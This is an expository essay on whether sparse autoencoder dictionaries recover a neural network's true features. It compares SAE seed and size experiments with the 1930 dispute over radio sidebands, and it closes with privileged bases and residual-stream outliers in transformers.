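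The second method, the meta-SAE, treats the atoms of an SAE as data and learns a sparse dictionary for them. Leask and colleagues trained one with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 atoms of a GPT-2 SAE, and it used an average of four meta-latents per atom. It broke the atom for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with E. A language model given the descriptions of an atom's meta-latents picked the matching atom from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

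The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance of the atoms, so its decompositions were far from complete. Breaking an atom into meaningful parts also does not show that the parts are more basic to the network. For example, the Haar vector (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 is a weighted sum of four sample vectors, but every sample vector is also a weighted sum of Haar vectors. The network might represent Einstein as a single item in some layers and as a combination of "German" and "scientist" in others.

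### Testing SAEs against random baselines

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs could recover a known dictionary. They generated vectors in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random atoms, with about 20 active at a time, and gave every SAE the correct number of atoms and average sparsity. They compared TopK with three other designs. BatchTopK sets the number of active latents per batch instead of per input, JumpReLU learns a cut-off for each latent, and Matryoshka builds a hierarchy into the dictionary.

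When every atom was equally likely to be active, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the atoms. BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. In a more realistic test, where some atoms were thousands of times more common than others, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the atoms, while the others recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common.

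This problem was harder than the ones SAEs usually face. The earlier condition for stable recovery compares the number of dimensions with k ln(N/k), which is about 101 here, already more than the 100 dimensions. For the Gemma SAEs in the same study, which have 160 active latents, it is about 980, well below their 2,304 dimensions. But TopK's success in the simpler test shows that the data contained enough information to identify the atoms. The other SAEs failed to find a dictionary that existed, so disagreement between trained SAEs cannot by itself show that there is no true dictionary.

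Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with restricted versions on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, where the true atoms are unknown. One version froze its atoms at their random starting values, another froze its encoder weights at theirs, and a "soft-frozen" version required each atom to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction.

The soft-frozen SAEs did nearly as well as ordinary ones. They explained 79 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent, and descriptions of their latents predicted activations with a score of 0.88, compared with 0.90. In a test of changing one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing other facts about Paris, they matched or beat the ordinary SAEs. The fully frozen versions did worse, explaining 58 to 60 percent of the variance. But with about 225 active latents, the best single latent for classifying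 a concept such as a text's sentiment had an accuracy of 0.70 in both an SAE with frozen atoms and an ordinary SAE.

The soft-frozen result is weaker evidence of randomness than it first appears. A similarity limit of 0.8 lets an atom turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction orthogonal to its starting point. The result still suggests that very different dictionaries can earn similar scores. If two soft-frozen atoms start orthogonal to each other and both turn as far as possible towards a third direction orthogonal to both, their similarity is only 0.36, so Paulo and Belrose would not count them as shared.

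Korznikov and colleagues also noticed that atoms in ordinary SAEs tended to stay near their starting values, and they suspect that training mostly makes small adjustments. If so, atoms partly reflect their random starting directions, which would help explain why dictionaries differ between seeds. They present their findings as a criticism of the usual SAE evaluations, which do not show whether an SAE has found the true features, rather than of SAEs in general.

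Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the network instead of the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether highlighted words in a text activated the latent. In many settings, especially in the larger models, its judgements were about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained network random noise in place of its word vectors, and accuracy fell almost to chance.

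One possible reason an SAE can recover sparse structure from an untrained layer is that text already has this structure and random layers preserve it. If an input vector is x = Dz with sparse coefficients z, multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the dictionary but keeps the coefficients. Heap and colleagues found some support for this explanation in toy models but left the cause open.

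Heap and colleagues also found a difference between random and trained networks that was not reflected in the scores. Latents from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract properties. Heap and colleagues therefore do not claim that SAEs learn nothing about trained networks. But a latent with a clear description might correspond to a fact about the text, and the description doesn't show whether the network's training had anything to do with it.

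### Atoms that recur

Peng and colleagues tested their recovery theorem's prediction that common features persist as the dictionary grows. They used two text-embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained TopK SAEs on 90 million texts, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms and 32 to 128 active latents.

They looked for one-to-one matches between the atoms of the 4,096-atom SAE and those of each of the five larger SAEs, again requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For the Gemini model, 72.6 percent of the atoms had a match at every larger size, and for the Nemotron model 69.4 percent did. When they matched latents by which texts activated them instead of by their atoms, the figures were 59.7 percent for Gemini and 66.4 percent for Nemotron. More common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

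They also trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms on different collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Between 26 and 59 percent of the atoms matched across pairs of collections. As a baseline, they ran principal component analysis on the same collections. At most 15 percent of the principal components matched, and the median was 1 percent. Similar covariance across the collections therefore does not fully explain the overlap between SAEs.

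The third test concerned feature splitting, in which a broad latent in a small SAE is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger SAE. One latent in the Gemini SAE with 512 atoms responded to nearly all the tested words beginning with "a". In the SAE with 2,048 atoms, the corresponding latent still responded to words beginning with "ah", but to only 24 percent of those beginning with "ab" and 34 percent of those beginning with "ap". Separate latents responded to these words instead, and their atoms were mixtures of a general "a" direction and a more specific one. In the SAE with 131,072 atoms, a latent for "a" again responded to at least 93 percent of each group, and there were also separate latents for "ab", "ap" and others.

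Peng and colleagues interpret the mixed atoms as "molecules" that SAEs learn when their dictionary is too small or their sparsity limit too strict. Splitting disappeared when they gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest. The median similarity between atoms for different "a" prefixes also fell from 0.144 with 32,768 atoms to 0.008 with 131,072.

This reverses Leask and colleagues' account. They decomposed the atoms of a large SAE into the latents of a smaller one, while Peng and colleagues decomposed the atoms of small SAEs into those of their largest one. Since both decompositions are possible, a decomposition alone does not show which atoms are fundamental. Peng and colleagues have more evidence for their direction, because their theory predicted that the broad latents would return. But they used the atoms of their largest SAE as stand-ins for the true ones, and an even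 larger SAE might split those too.

### Whether the findings conflict

The percentages are hard to compare directly because the experiments changed different things.

| What differed between the SAEs | Model | Atoms compared | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Pythia 160M, one MLP layer | 32,768 | 42% |
| Random seed | Llama 3 8B, one MLP layer | 131,072 | 30% |
| Dictionary size, up to 131,072 | Two embedding models | 4,096 | 69–73%, at all five larger sizes |
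| Training texts | Embedding models | 16,384 | 26–59% |

The 4,096 atoms in the third row come from a small dictionary, and small dictionaries mostly learn common features. About 2,970 of them persisted in the Gemini SAEs, which is 2.3 percent of the atoms in the largest one. That dictionary could still contain tens of thousands of atoms that would vary from run to run. The seed experiments also found many shared latents, since Paulo and Belrose's 30 percent amounts to about 39,000.

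The different matching rules probably explain less. Paulo and Belrose required both encoder weights and atoms to agree, whereas Peng and colleagues mostly compared atoms alone and maximised the number of matches. But Paulo and Belrose found almost the same fraction when they matched each latent to its nearest neighbour, and encoder and atom similarities were strongly correlated in their SAEs.

Sparsity could matter more. Peng and colleagues raised the number of active latents with dictionary size and think that many published SAEs use too few. But Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained from different seeds overlapped less when more latents were active. Both could be right if the best sparsity differs between models, but neither group measured how much SAEs vary between seeds at a sparsity it had independent reason to think correct.

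The choice of model is a larger gap in the evidence. Peng and colleagues used embeddings, which describe a whole text and are the final output of a model, while the seed experiments used activations for single tokens in the middle of a network. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next. Their two embedding models also agreed only partly. Of the 131,072 latents in the largest SAE for each model, about 11,000 had activations that correlated at 0.7 or more with those of a latent in the other model's SAE. These matches did include latents as specific as one for species of milkvetch.

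The results are compatible with a dictionary that has a stable core of common features and a variable remainder. Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that the stable latents account for most of the SAE's performance fits this well. It is still unclear whether the remainder contains definite features that current SAEs miss, as in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data, or regions where many sets of atoms would represent the activations equally well.

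### True features or useful ones

Some researchers take the permissive attitude towards this variation. Leask and colleagues advise training SAEs of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, such as detecting a concept in activations or steering a model's behaviour. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. Williams and colleagues (2025) defend a more general position, explanatory pluralism, which holds that different ways of dividing up a network can each be legitimate because they serve different explanations.

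Leask and colleagues apply this attitude only to SAEs. They are unsure whether canonical units exist and recommend looking for other methods that might find them. They also say they have no way to determine which dictionary size suits a given task, whereas an engineer choosing a basis for compression can compare how many bits each one needs.

Choosing one orthonormal basis over another, such as Haar over Fourier, loses no information, but choosing a small SAE for convenience means accepting a less accurate description of the activations. In Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, the squared error fell from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.14 with 98,304, at a similar sparsity. Replacing the layer's activations with the reconstructions preserved 91.5 percent of the model's predictive performance with the smallest SAE and 98 percent with the largest, on a scale where setting the activations to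 zero counts as 0 percent.

Other researchers want to find the features that the network really uses. Elhage and colleagues hoped to identify and list every feature in a model, and Olah (2023) hoped that such a list might make it possible to show, for example, that a model will never lie. Such an argument needs a complete dictionary. If 35 percent of an SAE's latents appear in none of eight others, failing to find a deception latent in one SAE is poor evidence that the network does not represent deception. A permissive researcher could still use the SAE to find examples of deception, but not to rule it out.

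Paulo and Belrose credit Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, with pointing out that this hope assumes both that a network has one objective decomposition into features and that SAEs can find it. The experiments with different seeds and sizes are mainly evidence against the second assumption, since an SAE can miss a decomposition that exists. Leask and colleagues also take their example of coloured shapes from Smith, and it bears on both assumptions. The sparsity penalty leads an SAE to learn "blue square" rather than "blue" and "square", so even a perfectly stable result would not show that the network uses the combined feature.

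Peng and colleagues defend both assumptions as a working theory. They compare scaling up SAEs to building larger particle accelerators, where each increase in size reveals more of the fundamental units. They also suggest that any efficient sparse description tends towards the same concepts, and point out that nearly all languages have words for things like rivers and knees. But languages also divide up many things differently, so the comparison fits at least as well with SAE dictionaries that share a stable core of concepts and differ in the rest.

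Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, take a position between the two. They want latents and concepts to correspond one to one, but the concepts are those a researcher wants to explain, at a level of detail the researcher chooses, rather than a set of true features. The right dictionary therefore depends on the researcher's purpose, but a dictionary can still be wrong for that purpose if it is too small, too large, or has redundant latents.

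They evaluated hundreds of SAEs by this standard and found that the latents contributing most to the total activation were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. This complicates the idea of a stable core, because those latents may be the hardest to describe. Zhang and Wang add that meeting their criteria does not guarantee that a latent is useful for causal explanations, which depends on whether and how later layers use it.

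## Filters, receivers and the dispute over radio sidebands

An engineer who only stores or describes a recording can choose its basis freely. But most signals end up in a receiver, which here means anything that takes a signal as input and acts on it, such as a filter, a radio set or an ear. The receiver's response depends on how it works, and some descriptions of the signal make that response much simpler to predict than others do.

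### What a filter does to an oscillation

A filter turns one signal into another. It is linear if scaling or adding inputs scales or adds the outputs in the same way. It is time-invariant if delaying the input only delays the output by the same amount. Electrical circuits with fixed components nearly meet both conditions.

Every filter of this kind turns the complex exponential e^(iωt), which combines a cosine and a sine of angular frequency ω, into a multiple of itself. To prove this, let y(t) be the filter's output. Delaying the input by a time s multiplies it by e^(−iωs), since e^(iω(t−s)) = e^(−iωs)e^(iωt). The new output is e^(−iωs)y(t) by linearity and y(t − s) by time invariance, so the two are equal. Setting t = s gives e^(−iωs)y(s) = y(0). Hence y(s) = y(0)e^(iωs) for every s, which is the input multiplied by the number y(0).

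An eigenvector of an operation is a vector that the operation only multiplies by a number, called the eigenvalue. Every linear time-invariant filter does this to complex exponentials, so all such filters share them as eigenvectors and differ only in their eigenvalues.

The Fourier vectors for four samples are sampled complex exponentials. The same proof covers them if delays are circular, so that the last sample moves to the front. Take the filter that averages each sample with the one before it, (xₙ + xₙ₋₁)/2. Its matrix in the sample basis is

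½ × [1, 0, 0, 1; 1, 1, 0, 0; 0, 1, 1, 0; 0, 0, 1, 1]

Each entry of Fourier vector k is iᵏ times the one before it, so the filter multiplies the vector by (1 + i⁻ᵏ)/2. In the Fourier basis, the filter's matrix is therefore diagonal, with entries 1, (1−i)/2, 0 and (1+i)/2. The filter leaves the constant vector unchanged and removes the one that alternates in sign at every sample. It reduces the oscillation with a period of four samples to 71 percent of its original amplitude and delays it by half a sample.

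The matrix is not diagonal in the Haar basis. The filter turns the step (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 into (0, ½, 0, −½), whose Haar coefficients are 0, 0.5, −0.35 and 0.35, so one nonzero coefficient becomes three. An engineer can still calculate the right output in the Haar basis or the sample basis, and averaging two samples directly takes less work than a Fourier transform. The advantage of the Fourier basis is that the filter acts on each coefficient independently.

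Since the four eigenvalues all differ, no other basis makes this matrix diagonal, apart from rescaled versions of the same vectors. A filter with repeated eigenvalues is diagonal in other bases too. For example, the filter that averages the two neighbours of each sample, (xₙ₋₁ + xₙ₊₁)/2, has eigenvalues 1, 0, −1 and 0. Because two of them are equal, the real vectors (1, 0, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 1, 0, −1)/√2, or any other basis of the same plane, can replace the complex vectors for k = 1 and k = 3. A filter that returns its input unchanged is diagonal in every basis.

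### Fleming's argument

In 1930, radio engineers argued over whether Fourier components were more than a mathematical convenience. A broadcasting station of the time sent out a carrier, a steady oscillation at the station's own frequency, and varied its amplitude in step with the sound. *Lecture 3* by Pauly (2026) explains that multiplying a message by a carrier moves the message's spectrum to the carrier's frequency. Sounds of up to 4.5 kilohertz (kHz, thousands of cycles per second) therefore spread the wave over 9 kHz, then the width of a European broadcasting channel. The frequencies on either side of the carrier are called its sidebands.

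Fleming (1930), in *The 'Wave Band' Theory of Wireless Transmission*, called this band of frequencies a "mathematical fiction". Fleming was the inventor of the first vacuum tube, the diode, and his article appeared in the journal *Nature*. He did not dispute the mathematics. For a note of angular frequency q and a carrier of angular frequency p, he gave the identity

cos qt · sin pt = ½ sin(p + q)t + ½ sin(p − q)t

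The left side is one oscillation whose height changes, and the right side is two steady oscillations at neighbouring frequencies. Fleming held that only the first corresponds to anything in nature. He compared the second to resolving gravity into two forces, along and perpendicular to a slope, to find how far a ball will roll. He argued that the division helps with the calculation, but there is only one actual force, and it points straight down.

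He concluded that regulators had no reason to confine stations to 9 kHz and should limit changes in amplitude instead. This mattered most for television, whose signals change much faster than sound. In the Wireless Engineer editorial *The "Wave-Band" Theory of Wireless Transmission* (1930), a writer who signed as G.W.O.H. took the article as a plea for the Baird Television Company, which resented the limits on its broadcasts.

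Most specialists already knew about sidebands by then. *The early history of amplitude modulation, sidebands and frequency-division-multiplex* (Tucker, 1971) traces their experimental demonstration to Mayer in 1875 and their theory to Rayleigh in 1894, though early radio engineers knew of neither and apparently rediscovered sidebands in 1915. *Notes on the Theory of Modulation* (Carson, 1922) already described the need to transmit a band of frequencies as well known.

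### One wave and two receivers

Fleming's example was the London station 2LO, whose carrier had a frequency of 842 kHz. His formula left out part of the wave. As G.W.O.H. pointed out, the amplitude of a broadcast carrier varies around a steady level, so the wave has three components rather than two. For a carrier of amplitude 1 and a note of 1 kHz at full strength, the wave is

(1 + cos qt) sin pt = sin pt + ½ sin(p + q)t + ½ sin(p − q)t

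The left side is a single 842 kHz oscillation whose amplitude varies between 0 and 2 a thousand times a second. The right side is the sum of three steady oscillations at 841, 842 and 843 kHz, with amplitudes ½, 1 and ½. The two sides are equal at every instant, so they have the same average power, 1.5 times that of the carrier alone. On the right, the relative powers of the three oscillations add up to ¼ + 1 + ¼, and on the left, the average of (1 + cos qt)² is also 1.5.

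Suppose one receiver is a filter 100 hertz wide, centred on 843 kHz. It passes the upper sideband and blocks the other two components, so its output is a steady tone of amplitude ½. A filter this narrow takes around 10 milliseconds to respond, too long to follow the height of the wave, which rises and falls every millisecond. A second receiver has a filter several kilohertz wide, followed by a detector that produces a current proportional to the height of the wave. That current follows 1 + cos qt, which a loudspeaker turns into the 1 kHz note.

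The right side of the equation makes the narrow filter's output easy to predict, and the left side does the same for the detector, though either side can explain both receivers. In *Mandelstam's demonstration of sidebands*, de Boer (2021) repeats an experiment that the physicist Leonid Mandelstam devised in the early days of radio. It uses a frequency meter with 13 metal reeds tuned to frequencies from 47 to 53 hertz. When the meter is connected to a 50-hertz supply, only the middle reed vibrates much. When de Boer switches the supply on and off twice a second, the reeds at 48 and 52 hertz vibrate too.

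De Boer explains this without sidebands. A 52-hertz reed gains two cycles a second on the supply, so a steady supply builds up the reed's motion for a quarter of a second and then undoes it over the next quarter-second. Switching the supply off during the quarter-seconds when it would oppose the motion lets the motion build up.

The same reasoning works for the narrow radio filter. The carrier slips by one cycle every millisecond relative to an 843 kHz resonator, and its changing height leaves a net push proportional to the average of (1 + cos qt)e^(−iqt). This average is ½, the amplitude of the sideband. It is a Fourier coefficient, even though the explanation is based only on a carrier of varying height.

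The detector's output depends on the relative phases of the three components. According to the August 1930 issue of Wireless Engineer, shifting the carrier by a quarter of a cycle relative to the sidebands makes the detector produce the octave of the note, here 2 kHz. The narrow filter would give the same steady tone as before. The detector is nonlinear, so its response to the whole wave is not the sum of its responses to the three components.

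### The replies

Nature (1930) printed the first replies on 8 February. Fortescue, of the City and Guilds College in London, pointed out that a sharply tuned receiver keeps oscillating after the incoming wave weakens, so it can't follow sudden changes. A receiver that can follow them inevitably picks up a wide range of frequencies. He concluded that the existence of sidebands was only a matter of point of view, since television would need a wide band either way.

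Bedford went further into how receivers work. The current y in a simple tuned circuit obeys an equation of the form

y″ + By′ + Cy = f(t)

where f is the incoming signal and B and C are constants. He knew of no general way to solve this directly when f is an oscillation of varying height. Once f is a sum of steady sines, each has a standard solution, and the solutions add up. If the circuit multiplies the sines at p + q and p − q by the same factor g, they recombine into g cos qt · sin pt, and one could regard the sidebands as a fiction. Most circuits change the two differently, so the terms don't recombine into a carrier of varying height. Bedford saw this as the basis for calling sidebands real. In the same way, the four-sample average multiplied each Fourier vector by its own number.

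Fleming responded that a selective receiver would lose high notes if sidebands existed, and that this did not happen. Musical notes run from about 40 to 4,000 hertz. On a 193 kHz carrier, the sidebands of the highest notes would lie 8 kHz apart, about 4 percent of the carrier's frequency, and a selective receiver could not respond equally to both. Fortescue answered that such receivers certainly did lose high notes, as anyone with a well-controlled receiver could hear. Two weeks earlier he had called the matter a choice of viewpoint, but he now wrote that sidebands exist "in every sense of the word".

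His second letter was one of several that Nature (1930) printed on 22 February. Glazebrook solved Bedford's equation for a receiver tuned to the upper sideband and found a large response unless the circuit was heavily damped. Ratcliffe, at Cambridge, cited experiments by Bown, Martin and Potter, who received a carrier and its two sidebands separately and found that electrically charged layers of the atmosphere had affected the three differently. He also pointed out that the transatlantic telephone service sent one sideband by itself.

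That service, which de Boer dates from 1927, is hard to explain with Fleming's account. If the station sends only the 843 kHz component, the wave has a constant height, yet it still carries the note. The receiver adds its own 842 kHz oscillation, and the height of the sum rises and falls a thousand times a second. If the added oscillation is at 842.02 kHz instead, the note comes out at 980 hertz. Fitch (1930), in *The "Stenode Radiostat" System*, adds that an oscillation on the wrong side of the sideband turns high notes into low ones and vice versa. Telephone engineers used this to keep transatlantic calls secret.

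Fitch was writing about Robinson's Stenode, a receiver that some people took as proof that sidebands did not exist. Its quartz filter passed a band only 20 to 50 hertz wide, yet the receiver reproduced speech and music well. Fitch thought it responded to small accidental changes in the carrier's frequency. Another possible explanation is that a resonant filter weakens sidebands without removing them. A simple resonator 50 hertz wide passes about 2.5 percent of the amplitude of a component 1 kHz from its resonant frequency, and 0.6 percent at 4 kHz. The Stenode's audio amplifier corrected for exaggerated low notes, which would help restore the high ones.

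De Boer found that the argument continued into 1931 and that few people sided with Fleming. A Russian magazine later reported that Mandelstam's reeds had changed Fleming's mind, but de Boer thinks this is probably untrue.

### Receivers that need different bases

The Fourier basis makes every time-invariant filter diagonal, so it suits several of them in a row. Other combinations of receivers may have no basis that suits them all. If two operations share a basis of eigenvectors, each one multiplies every coefficient in that basis by a number, so they commute, meaning that their order makes no difference. Conversely, if two operations commute and each has a basis of eigenvectors, they share such a basis.

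Cutting a signal in time does not commute with cutting it in frequency. Suppose a signal has four samples. One receiver keeps the first two samples and sets the others to zero, and another removes the fastest alternation, the Fourier component for k = 2. Removing that component from the click (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (−¼, ¼, ¾, ¼), as in the earlier example, and keeping only the first two samples then leaves (−¼, ¼, 0, 0). If the time cut comes first, it removes the click entirely and the result is zero.

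The two cuts share two eigenvectors. Both leave (1, 1, 0, 0) unchanged, while (0, 0, 1, 1) is unchanged by the frequency cut and reduced to zero by the time cut. Their eigenvectors differ only in the remaining plane, where the time cut has (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), and the frequency cut has (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), at 45 degrees to the first pair. An engineer working with both receivers can therefore use two basis vectors that suit both, but must choose which receiver the other two will suit.

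The conflict can be small for longer signals and gradual cuts. A pulse that fits well inside both the time window and the frequency band passes through either cut almost unchanged, so it is nearly an eigenvector of both. The uncertainty bound limits how tightly the two cuts can confine a signal and still leave it almost unchanged.

### Coding for the ear

Formats such as MP3 use perceptual coding, which allows errors that listeners are unlikely to hear. Different places in the inner ear respond to different frequencies, roughly like a row of overlapping filters. A loud sound masks weaker sounds at nearby frequencies. The encoder estimates how much error would go unheard in each frequency band, then rounds the band's coefficients just finely enough to keep the error below that level.

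Squared error is a poor measure of how audible an error is, because a listener may miss an error close to a loud tone but easily hear one with the same energy two octaves away. Rounding the samples tends to spread the error over all frequencies, whereas rounding frequency coefficients lets the encoder put more of it at frequencies where the sound is loud and masks it.

The ear is also sensitive to timing. An MP3 encoder usually uses blocks of 576 frequency coefficients, and the error in each coefficient spreads over the whole block in time. If a drum stroke comes near the end of a block, some of the error falls in the silence before it. A loud sound masks what comes before it for only a few milliseconds, so the listener may hear a faint noise ahead of the stroke. The encoder avoids this by switching to blocks of 192 coefficients, which have lower frequency resolution.

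The ear can act like either of the two radio receivers, depending on the sound. G.W.O.H. gave the example of two low organ notes a semitone apart, which listeners hear as one note of varying loudness. Notes further apart excite different parts of the inner ear, and listeners hear them separately. Hearing therefore favours descriptions that are local in both time and frequency, but it doesn't determine a particular basis. MP3 and its successor AAC, for example, use different transforms.

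### Simplest or real

The eigenvector proof supports the conclusion that a receiver makes a certain description of a signal the simplest to use, but not that it makes the parts in that description real. Fleming could have accepted the first conclusion, since he wrote in his February letter that anyone may use whatever mathematical devices help to solve equations. But he wrongly inferred that, because sidebands were one description among several, a station could widen them without disturbing receivers tuned to nearby frequencies. G.W.O.H. replied that a 1,000 kHz carrier with a 1 kHz note disturbs other receivers exactly as three unmodulated transmitters at 999, 1,000 and 1,001 kHz would.

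In the last of the February letters, G. B. Brown argued that existence can't depend on a point of view. He proposed that a modulated wave's Fourier components exist if the wave affects circuits tuned to them. Sidebands meet this test, but so does almost anything else, because an engineer can build a receiver that calculates a signal's inner product with any given vector. A Haar receiver would respond to the wave's Haar components, so by Brown's test those would exist as well.

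Ratcliffe's evidence is stronger because nobody designed the atmosphere to separate sidebands. The atmosphere and ordinary circuits change little during a signal, so they are close to time-invariant, and oscillations of different frequencies pass through them independently. A Haar receiver, by contrast, needs special construction and must be synchronized to the start of each block of samples. This difference gives engineers a reason beyond convenience to treat sidebands as separate things with effects of their own.

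Separating a modulated wave into three components with filters doesn't show that it began as three waves. G.W.O.H. noted that one aerial carrying a current of varying amplitude and three aerials carrying steady currents can send out identical waves, and he considered it immaterial whether the components had ever existed separately. He imagined two investigators studying 2LO's wave. One, using equipment that traces the wave's amplitude, would report a single frequency with varying amplitude. The other, using a set of sharply tuned resonators, would report many frequencies of constant amplitude. G.W.O.H. gave the second full marks and took a few off the first, but only for using the word "frequency" for something that does not repeat exactly.

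He also rejected Fleming's comparison with gravity, because the single downward force is itself the sum of the pulls of every particle in the Earth. Fleming's ball does respond to the component of gravity along the slope, since the plane balances the other component. On a steeper plane, the ball would respond to a different component of the same force.

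## How a network's later layers distinguish between representations

A time-invariant filter acts on each Fourier coefficient separately, which makes the Fourier basis especially convenient for describing the filter. The later layers of a neural network can likewise make some descriptions of an activation vector simpler than others. In a network, however, training sets both the activations and the weights that act on them. The network can therefore use another basis for its activations and still compute the same outputs, as long as the next layer's weights change to match.

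### Changes of basis that the weights can absorb

Suppose one layer computes h = W₁x and the next computes W₂h, with no nonlinearity in between. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹ changes the activation vector to Mh but leaves every output the same, because W₂M⁻¹MW₁x = W₂W₁x. The individual entries of h therefore have no significance of their own.

The freedom to choose a basis doesn't make all directions alike within one network. If h is the activation vector and w is a row of the next layer's weight matrix W₂, that layer computes the inner product ⟨w, h⟩. Changing the basis with an invertible matrix M replaces h with Mh and w with wM⁻¹. The inner product stays the same, so the numbers the next layer computes don't depend on the arbitrary choice of coordinates.

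A ReLU between the two layers removes most of the freedom to change basis. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The next layer can't undo the effect of the rotation, because the ReLU discards different information when the vector is rotated first.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes of basis survive. They looked for invertible matrices A with a matching matrix B such that ReLU(Ah) = B·ReLU(h) for every h. The next layer can then absorb B. The only such matrices reorder the entries of h and multiply each by a positive number. A short proof uses the columns a₁, a₂, … of A and the coordinate vectors e₁, e₂, …:

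- The ReLU turns −eⱼ into zero, so it must also turn −aⱼ into zero. Hence A has no negative entries.
- If h has no negative entries either, the ReLU changes neither h nor Ah, so Ah = Bh. Hence A = B.
- The ReLU turns eᵢ − eⱼ into eᵢ, so it must turn aᵢ − aⱼ into aᵢ. Wherever aᵢ is positive, aⱼ must therefore be zero.

Each row of A then has a single positive entry, and so does each column, because A is invertible. For the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function that some networks use instead, A can only reorder the coordinates.

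A layer of ReLUs therefore has a privileged basis, whose directions are the individual neurons. To test whether this matters in practice, Godfrey and colleagues transformed one layer's values just before the ReLU in a small image classifier, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. Randomly reordering and rescaling the values reduced accuracy much less than randomly rotating them. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, rotated one layer after another in a similar network, retraining the later layers each time. The error rose about as much as when they gave the frozen layers random weights instead of trained ones.

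The ReLU also seems to affect what individual neurons represent. Godfrey and colleagues counted how many units in a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, matched concepts from a fixed list. The count fell as they rotated the basis away from the neurons. Rotation made no difference in a version they trained without the ReLU at the point they measured, and it raised the count in another network that had no ReLU there. But both of these networks had far fewer matching units before rotation.

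A privileged basis need not hold the same features in every network. Brown and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random weights and matched their neurons as closely as they could. The match did not improve when they made the networks up to 32 times wider, and at most widths trained networks matched worse than untrained ones. Godfrey and colleagues connected the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, allowing only reordering and rescaling of neurons. At most layers this lowered accuracy by less than about 10 percentage points, while an unrestricted linear connection barely lowered it. Independently trained networks thus differ partly in the order and scale of their neurons, but also in how they divide information among those neurons.

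### The residual stream and its outliers

A transformer applies no elementwise nonlinearity directly to its residual stream. Every component first multiplies the vector by a matrix, and writes its output through another matrix. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that applying the same change of basis to all these matrices would therefore give a network that computes the same function in different coordinates.

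The rescaling step slightly narrows the allowed changes of basis. Many transformers use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. Rotations preserve that quantity, but stretching does not. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, describes the remaining symmetry as exact, provided the same rotation is applied to all the matrices that read from or write to the stream. Because rotations preserve angles, the cosine similarity between two SAE atoms is the same in every equivalent version of the network. If any invertible change of basis were allowed, any two different directions could be made orthogonal.

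Dettmers found that in large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times as large as any other. Such large values would be unlikely if features pointed in random directions, because each feature would contribute only about 1/√d of its length to each of the d coordinates. In a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 dimensions, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer sometimes took extreme values.

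The measure was kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of a list's entries divided by the square of their average second power, with the mean subtracted from the entries first. Gaussian numbers have a kurtosis of 3, and the entries of a random direction in many dimensions look Gaussian. In contrast, a list of 1,280 entries, with one entry of 20 and the rest split almost equally between 1 and −1, has a kurtosis of about 73. The model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, but a random rotation brought it almost exactly to 3.

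They then tested possible causes.

- LayerNorm, the usual rescaling step, depends slightly on the coordinates. Replacing it with a version that gives the same result in any rotated basis left the outliers in place.
- Rounding errors might favour some coordinates. But rotating all the matrices of the finished model changed its test loss by much less than a change of random seed does.
- They trained two more models with fixed random rotations wherever a layer read from or wrote to the stream. Both performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3. When all layers shared one rotation, the outliers reappeared in the coordinates that the layers used for their own computation. When every rotation was different, they almost vanished.

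The outliers therefore seem to come from many layers training in the same coordinates, and the network performs equally well without them. The remaining possible cause was Adam, the usual training algorithm, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients (the slopes of the loss with respect to the weight). If plain gradient descent would move two weights by a multiple of (3, 1), Adam's first step moves both equally, along (1, 1). In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, gradient descent's step is a multiple of (2, 4), and Adam again moves along (1, 1). Rotated back to the original coordinates, that step points along (1, 0) instead of (1, 1), so Adam's path depends on the coordinates in which the computer stores the weights.

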